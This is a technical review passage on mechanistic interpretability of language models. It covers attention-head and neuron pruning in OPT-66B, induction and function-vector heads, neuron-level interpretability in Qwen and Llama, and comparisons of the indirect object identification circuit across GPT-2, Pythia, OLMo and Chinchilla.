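Importance of head h = average of | A_h · ∂L/∂A_h |

Here A_h is the head's output, L is the model's loss on the correct answer, and ∂L/∂A_h is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output became zero. If the output is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), the product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the head scores 0.1 on that example. One forward and one backward pass through the data are enough to score all 4,608 heads.

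Bansal and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring heads and blocks, first separately and then together, in steps of 10% until accuracy began to fall noticeably.

| Examples in the prompt | Heads alone | Blocks alone | Heads and blocks together | Accuracy lost when removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 70% | About 20% | 70% and 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | About 70% | About 10% | 70% and 10% | 6 points |
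| 5 | About 70% | About 10% | 60% and 20% | 4 points |

In the first row, the researchers removed about 24 billion of the 66 billion parameters and lost 5 points of average accuracy.

The most important heads were in the middle layers, and the most important feed-forward blocks were in the later ones. With zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single feed-forward block from the first 30 layers either left accuracy unchanged or improved it on most tests. With five examples, some of the early blocks mattered too.

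Different tasks rely on many of the same heads. The head rankings for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common sense, were least similar to the ranking for ReCoRD, a reading test. Each had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with ReCoRD, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top heads for COPA and 76% of those for Winogrande, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The other 70% of heads still matter, because accuracy on COPA and Winogrande with no examples in the prompt fell sharply when the researchers removed them.

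The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high, since Bansal and colleagues scored the heads on the same tasks they used to measure the damage. A ranking of heads averaged over all 14 tests worked nearly as well as the task's own ranking on MathQA, a new test, but less well on LAMBADA. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) shows the same problem with single heads. Removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%, but the paper's charts show the best head to remove for each type of problem, and the best of many removals will often seem to help by luck.

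The 14 tests are also mostly multiple choice. After losing a quarter of its layers, Llama 2 7B kept its score on a multiple-choice test but could no longer write a summary, so the shortened OPT-66B may also have lost abilities that these tests don't measure.

### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and raises the probability that this token comes next. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, the head attends to "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal copying.

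Bansal and colleagues looked for induction heads in OPT-66B, which is about five times as large as the largest model Olsson's group had considered. They fed it repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head on prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying means raising the probability of the token the head attends to. Only a few heads, all in the upper half of the network, did well at prefix matching, while many more could copy.

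The researchers then removed heads in order, starting with the least important for the 14 tasks, and added up the skill scores of those that remained. Removing the first 20% of heads left most of the total prefix-matching score intact, and the score fell steeply only after 40% were removed. Heads that match prefixes therefore tend to be important for the tasks. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so unimportant heads also copy.

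This overlap doesn't show that the heads matter because they do induction. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

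Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the 12 models none did. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the best induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm.

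The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples in Pythia-70M. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and none changed in the other direction.

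The overlap that Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B could therefore come from heads that also encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt did not test OPT, and their largest model has about a tenth as many parameters as OPT-66B. The gap between the two kinds of head widened with size in their models, so it is unlikely to close in OPT-66B.

### Was OPT-66B undertrained?

Bansal and colleagues suggested that OPT-66B has so many unneeded heads because large language models may be undertrained. Meta trained the model on about 4.5 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20. If undertraining is the cause, longer training should make more of the heads useful.

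A direct test would score the heads at successive checkpoints of one model and check whether the share that can be removed shrinks. Too few OPT checkpoints are public for this, but Pythia's would be enough. The evidence so far is indirect. When individual weights were pruned to 50% sparsity, perplexity did not worsen in the largest OPT models but worsened a lot in Llama 2 70B, which supports the conjecture.

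Researchers have found spare heads in very different models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed a large share of the heads from a translation model and from BERT with little effect. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, and perplexity improved by 0.92 on the benchmark used to choose them. The pruned model also recited 91.5% fewer of the training passages that the original had memorised. The removed heads were therefore redundant only for that benchmark, since they had helped the model recite.

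In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for spare heads. They scored each head by the share of attention it gives to the first token, the usual attention sink, then removed the heads with the highest scores. They report accuracy as an average over eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
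| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Sok and colleagues argue that many heads in the deeper layers serve little useful function and put their surplus attention on the first token. Longer training would not necessarily make these heads useful, since Llama 3.1 8B has many of them despite being trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

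Still, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by about 4 points when a quarter of its heads were removed, while OPT-66B's fell only a little when 70% were removed. The conjecture predicts a difference in this direction. But the difference could also arise because OPT-66B is eight times as large and has more than four times as many heads, or because Bansal and colleagues chose which heads to remove by their effect on each task. Undertraining may help explain why OPT has so many spare heads, but it can't be the only reason that language models have them.

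### Dead neurons in the first half of the network

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the feed-forward neurons of OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material through the models and noted which neurons ever had a non-zero output. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them do this on a single GPU.

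Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never activated across 20 million tokens. They call these neurons dead, although some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample. All of the dead neurons are in the first half of the network. This fits the finding by Bansal and colleagues that removing any one of OPT-66B's early feed-forward blocks usually did little harm to its performance.

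Larger OPT models have more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons in the early layers switch on less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as particular words. The number of such patterns is limited, so a large model can have separate neurons for each and still have some left over. But the larger OPT models were also trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, which could have left more neurons unused.

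OPT-350M is an exception, with no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues think this may be because it applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other OPT models apply it before.

### Neurons for words and positions

Some of the live neurons in the early layers respond to a single word. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it activates at least 95% of the time when one of them appears. OPT-66B has 5,351 of these, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. One responds to "weather" in several spellings. Other neurons respond to particular sequences of two or three tokens.

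When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the residual stream. Voita and colleagues worked out which tokens each vector makes more or less likely. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, actively removing information about the current token. Earlier researchers had looked only at what a neuron promotes, and assumed that this information was gradually obscured by new information.

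Positional neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the words. In the smaller OPT models, many of them switch on and off in regular bands of positions. Ten such neurons in the second layer of OPT-125M have shifted bands that together cover the whole text, so the model can compute a token's position quite precisely. OPT models with 6.7 billion or more parameters have no such bands and use cruder neurons, such as ones that respond only before or after a certain point.

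To find out whether these neurons depend on OPT's position vectors, Voita and colleagues trained two 125M models, one with the vectors and one without. Both developed positional neurons, but only the model with the vectors developed the regular bands, which emerged between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. Llama has no position vectors in its residual stream either, so it may have positional neurons without the regular bands, but these experiments on OPT don't settle that.

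### Skipping inactive neurons in OPT and Llama

Leaving out constant terms, the output of a neuron in OPT is

a = max(0, w · x)

and in Llama it is

a = s(g · x) × (u · x), where s(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the input to the feed-forward layer and w, g and u are the neuron's weights. An OPT neuron outputs exactly zero whenever w · x is negative, which covers half of all possible inputs. A Llama neuron outputs exactly zero only if g · x or u · x is zero, which almost never happens. Its output can be large even when g · x is negative, because s falls as low as −0.28. If u · x is 20, for example, the neuron can output −5.6.

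If a neuron outputs zero, software can skip it without changing the model's answer. Each neuron in OPT-66B has 9,216 incoming and 9,216 outgoing weights, and skipping the neuron saves the time the chip would spend reading them. Computing whether a neuron is off requires its incoming weights, so to skip those too, the software has to predict which neurons will be off, usually with a small extra network. This worked on OPT, but for Llama engineers had to either treat every output below some threshold as zero and accept the error, or replace SwiGLU with ReLU and train the model further.

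The error from a threshold can be small. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU neurons. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the outputs in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would raise perplexity by about 6%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed. The share fell with size in all four dense families tested, which were Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Granite. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token.

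Larger OPT models also use a smaller share of their neurons, so this trend has appeared in five families, although "use" is defined differently for OPT. The savings have been shown less widely, because both 2026 tests computed all the outputs before discarding the weak ones. These tests show how many neurons a model could do without, but software would still have to predict which ones to skip in order to save computation.

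### Neurons that reappear in another training run

If two models learn the same neurons, a description of a neuron in one may also apply to its counterpart in the other. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested an easy case, five GPT-2 small models with the same design but different random seeds. They ran five million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one model, looked for the neuron in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

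Some correlation would arise by chance, so they took each neuron's best correlation with the other model's neurons and subtracted its best correlation with a randomly mixed version of them. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a chance level of 0.2 would qualify. The table shows the average percentage of universal neurons at three points in training, with two other cut-offs for comparison.

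| Cut-off | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Zeroing them changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons did, most of all in the first layer. This comparison is hard to weigh because the size of the other group is unclear. The paper reports that zeroing all non-universal neurons barely changed the predictions, which would be astonishing if it means about 94% of the model's neurons. But the method section calls them "control" neurons, so the group may have been smaller.

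At the 0.5 cut-off, about 19 in 20 neurons have no close counterpart even in a model with the same design, so a researcher can't expect a list of neurons from GPT-2 to apply to Llama. But the models could still represent the same concepts, divided differently among their neurons.

### Single neurons in Qwen and Llama

Many interpretability researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at once. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons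 give an equally sparse description of a model's computation without the extra network.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, examines neurons in Qwen3-32B. A SwiGLU neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the essay counts these two "poles" separately. It estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

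Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, but the standard for what counts as one job has changed too. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably count two jobs, while Cammarata counts one that has grown. He calls the audits preliminary and acknowledges that the percentages depend on whether such cases count as one job or several.

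Not all other researchers were convinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Goodfire's follow-up by Tigges and colleagues relies less on judgement. They had AI agents describe each neuron they examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to another model. Using a neuron's description, that model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage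 from removing the neuron. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related results from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Their main example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

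Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers agree that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed, and that many seemingly unrelated triggers have something in common. This view is more credible because they reached it with different methods and on different model families. But the 90% and the 1% measure different things. Cammarata counts the jobs a pole has across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap count what a neuron adds on a single occasion. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would pass both tests, so neither result means that each neuron stands for one concept.

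Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Reading one neuron is therefore not enough to find out what a model knows about a subject.

Both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 use SwiGLU, so their agreement is weak evidence about OPT or GPT-2. It is also unclear how far it extends to closed models. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters but is also open. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some to carry over. Anthropic could run these tests on Claude, but Shone and Dunlap used open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,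 Part 2*. In those models, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier.

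## One circuit looked for in several models

Two models could solve a task by the same steps, even though a list of neurons from one is a poor guide to the other. Researchers have tested this most closely with indirect object identification, a small grammatical task whose circuit in GPT-2 small is known in unusual detail. They have looked for the same circuit in Pythia and OLMo models, and Google DeepMind has tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a closed model.

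### One sentence in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

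Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. On average, the indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues sorted them into seven classes (the "S" in S-inhibition stands for "subject"):

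| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
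| Negative name-mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | Mostly a name, if the name movers fail |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and pass on its position. The induction heads do the same less directly, using information the previous-token heads stored at "went". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

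### Tracing the circuit backwards

To find these heads, the researchers worked backward from the model's output. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second.

In ordinary activation patching, changing one head's output also affects all the later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values so that the change reaches only a chosen target. When the target is the final logits, a fall in the logit difference means that the head was directly raising the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John".

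Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them pushed the model toward the right answer, and gave an average of 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

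The researchers next looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Four heads had a large effect by that path. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called the four S-inhibition heads. They then used path patching to find which heads affected the S-inhibition heads, and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

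The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the name signal was random but the position signal was right, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the reversed position, it fell to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The heads therefore rely mainly on position. This position seems to be relative, since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

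### How well the circuit explains the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. If F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's, the three tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original difference.
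- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small after removing any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. The worst case found was 3.09.
- **Minimality:** for each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A good faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. The completeness test exists because a model may have two mechanisms for the same job. A circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism disables the circuit while the model still works.

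For example, when the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspect that dropout during training causes this. They found no large gap between the circuit and the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. The gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, appeared only when they searched for the most damaging sets. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

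Minimality is easy to satisfy, since a head passes with an effect of 1%. The explanation also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which ran normally throughout. The model could not do the task without the feed-forward blocks after the first layer.

Researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake, which is better evidence for it. If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names were introduced and before John gives something away. The model then preferred the subject, John, 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

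Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that patching results can also depend on the contrasting sentences. Their method needs no contrasting sentences and looks for patterns in the loss gradients that are shared by several paraphrases of a prompt. The ten heads it ranked highest in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit, so at least the main heads are not an artefact of the sentences Wang and colleagues chose.

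The circuit's details may change with model size, even within the GPT-2 family. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that few heads affect the output directly, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

### The same steps in Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows this circuit and those for three other simple tasks through Pythia's public checkpoints. Tracing each by hand would have taken too long, so the team used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They found circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured performance in models of up to 12 billion.

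Abilities appeared in much the same order at every size. Induction heads emerged soon after two billion training tokens in most models. The models next learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Name movers emerged between two and eight billion tokens, just before or while the models learned to identify indirect objects. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned this last task fastest, the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the pace of the 160M model, and Pythia-70M never learned it.

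Tigges and colleagues then worked out the algorithm in the fully trained Pythia-160M and found steps very similar to GPT-2's, in which induction heads feed into S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers. To see whether this held during training, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads at each step of the algorithm by the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence that step. This ratio stayed above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. It was stable over training and similarly high in larger models, up to 2.8B parameters.

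The particular heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about four billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model still did the task because other heads took over. A map of the circuit made at 20 billion tokens would still have shown the right steps at 40 billion, but it would have included a head that no longer did its part. In larger models, the circuit used more components, and these generally changed less.

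Some of the steps differed too. The Pythia-160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models' circuits do. GPT-2 and Pythia both have heads that lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 these heads, called negative name movers, hurt performance on the task. Their counterparts in Pythia help because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, "John".

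The evidence for a stable algorithm is good but limited by the method. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that passed a test for a known class, so they could show that GPT-2's classes account for much of the effect in Pythia, but they would have missed a new class. At some steps, nearly half the effect may have come from outside the counted heads. All the models also share one design and one set of training text, and Tigges and colleagues say the results may not extend to other families.

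### Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) compares models from three families. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, about one billion of them active. All three models gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in at least 99.6% of 500 prompts.

Xu selected heads by where they attend. For example, heads that attend from the last token to the indirect object counted as name movers, and heads that attend to the subject counted as S-inhibition heads. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. As a control, Xu did the same ten times with an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

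The table gives changes in percentage points. The controls show the average and standard deviation over the ten draws.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random control for name movers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
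| Five S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for S-inhibition | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. The drops for OLMo's S-inhibition heads and OLMoE's name movers are well outside the range of the random controls, but the drop for OLMo's name movers is not. Pythia's fall of 82 points is the largest, but Xu's table of ten-draw controls has no entry for previous-token heads. Removing those heads left Pythia's accuracy at choosing a later year unchanged, so it did not simply break the model.

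These results seem to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers at work in Pythia models of this size. Part of the explanation is that Tigges and colleagues followed an effect along particular paths, while Xu removed whole groups of heads and let the rest of the model compensate. GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its logit difference without its name movers, so Xu's test might well have missed their role there too. The familiar heads do matter in Pythia, although removing the name movers alone doesn't show it. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to favor the subject.

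The choice of score also matters. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely affected accuracy but cut the average logit difference, the right name's margin over the wrong one, from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu also tested three other tasks and concluded that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main class of heads at a similar strength. This somewhat overstates the differences, because previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE on a task that asks which person lives in which city, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

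A more serious problem is that Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is probably wrong. Xu reports that the model prefers the indirect object only 57% of the time, barely above chance, and ranks it first in 13% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found a preference of 99.3% on similar sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy from a separate run. One possible cause is that some of Xu's words are not single tokens in GPT-2. Xu checked this for the three larger models but does not mention checking it for GPT-2.

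The error doesn't directly affect the results for the larger models, whose baselines look reasonable. But it led Xu to treat GPT-2 small as unable to do the task and leave it out of the ablations, so the method was never tried on the one model whose circuit was already known in detail. Xu, the paper's only author, studied one training run of each model, so nobody knows whether another run of Pythia 1B would depend on the same class. The comparison gives good reason not to infer a head's importance from its attention pattern, but it is much weaker evidence that the three families use different algorithms.

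### Shared concepts in different layers

Two models could also represent the same things but process them in different places. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examines this possibility in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, covering 58 Python constructs, such as loops and imports, and 57 Rust constructs.

Wilam's "circuits" are sets of neurons and don't include the connections that Wang and colleagues traced. For each construct, Wilam wrote many varied prompts containing it and kept the feed-forward neurons that were active in all of them. Other prompts used the same keyword outside its normal role, such as "for" in a comment. If 1,000 neurons are active for every loop and 900 of them are also active when "for" appears only in a comment, 10% of the set is specific to the concept.

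The constructs with the largest specific share were broadly the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the specific share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The sets for a group of six Python keywords were already large by layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek.

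The two models may agree on the ranking partly because they received the same prompts and because, according to Wilam, much of a construct's score depends on how ambiguous its keyword is. The agreement also has clear exceptions. In Qwen, simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break" had an average specific share of 31%, compared with 9% for constructs such as loops. In DeepSeek, the averages were 14% and 15%.

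The differences in growth are also uncertain, because Wilam used the same threshold for both models, counting a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.5. If one model's activations are smaller overall, its sets will look smaller too. As a causal check, Wilam removed the neurons specific to each of several constructs in one of the four combinations, Qwen on Python. Four constructs passed clearly, two were marginal, and "break" failed.

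If the difference in layers is real, a probe or edit tuned to layer 18 of Qwen would target the wrong layer in DeepSeek, even if both models represent the construct.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) worked at Google DeepMind, which gave them access to its closed model Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to study how the model finds the letter of the right answer once it has identified that answer.

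Only the largest of the three Chinchilla models compared could match the correct answer to its letter. The 7B model scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The 70B model scored 68% with letters. A circuit study of the 7B model could not have found the mechanism for choosing the right letter.

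The standard methods worked at this size. Once the final normalisation is fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward blocks, so a single run gives every component's direct effect. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

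The most interesting heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, resemble GPT-2's name movers. They attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads attend to the text of the right answer and send a signal that directs the correct letter heads to its letter, such as "C" if the answer is the third option.

The meaning of that signal was harder to determine. The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys into three dimensions without hurting performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. This suggested that the heads select an item by its position in the list, whatever its label.

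New prompts only partly supported that description. It still held when the researchers changed the punctuation or removed the introduction. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

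Patching also showed that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain. Later parts of the model may compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

The Chinchilla study is good evidence that circuit methods can work on a large closed model when its owner allows it. It doesn't show that a circuit found in an open model also exists in a closed one, because Lieberum and colleagues did not look for the indirect object circuit in Chinchilla or for the "correct letter" heads in an open model.

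### What it means for two circuits to be the same

Some of the disagreement about these results comes from different ideas of what should match between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a finding about one model could hold for another. The last column applies them to the studies above.

| Sense | What has to match | Evidence |
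|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | Name movers perform the last step in GPT-2 small and Pythia; their role in OLMo and OLMoE is less certain |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Name movers appear after 2–8 billion tokens across Pythia sizes; GPT-2 has no public checkpoints to compare |
| Positional | Its layer | The job moves between heads during one Pythia run; the code models differ by 10 layers or more |
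| Relational | The components it works with | S-inhibition heads steer name movers in GPT-2 and Pythia, but Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads |
| Configurational | The geometry of its weights or activations | Chinchilla's four clusters of keys, with no second model to compare |

Trott tested two of these senses on previous-token heads, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the runs, after about two billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in their strength during training. Because the runs also shuffled the training text differently, the timing can't depend on a particular order. The heads' layer was much less consistent, and in the 14M model the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads by attention alone,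 so the test doesn't show that they do the same job, and Xu's results are a reason to check whether they do.

Trott considers a shared function the only strictly necessary match between two circuits, but argues that agreement in timing or connections makes it more likely that they are the same. This seems right for Pythia, where the name movers' links to the S-inhibition heads are better evidence of a match than their attention to a name.

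Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuit in any new model, so nobody will need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the circuits differ. The tools also need access to a model's internals. Outsiders don't have that access for most closed models and have to rely on predictions from open ones.

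## Addition in open models and in Claude

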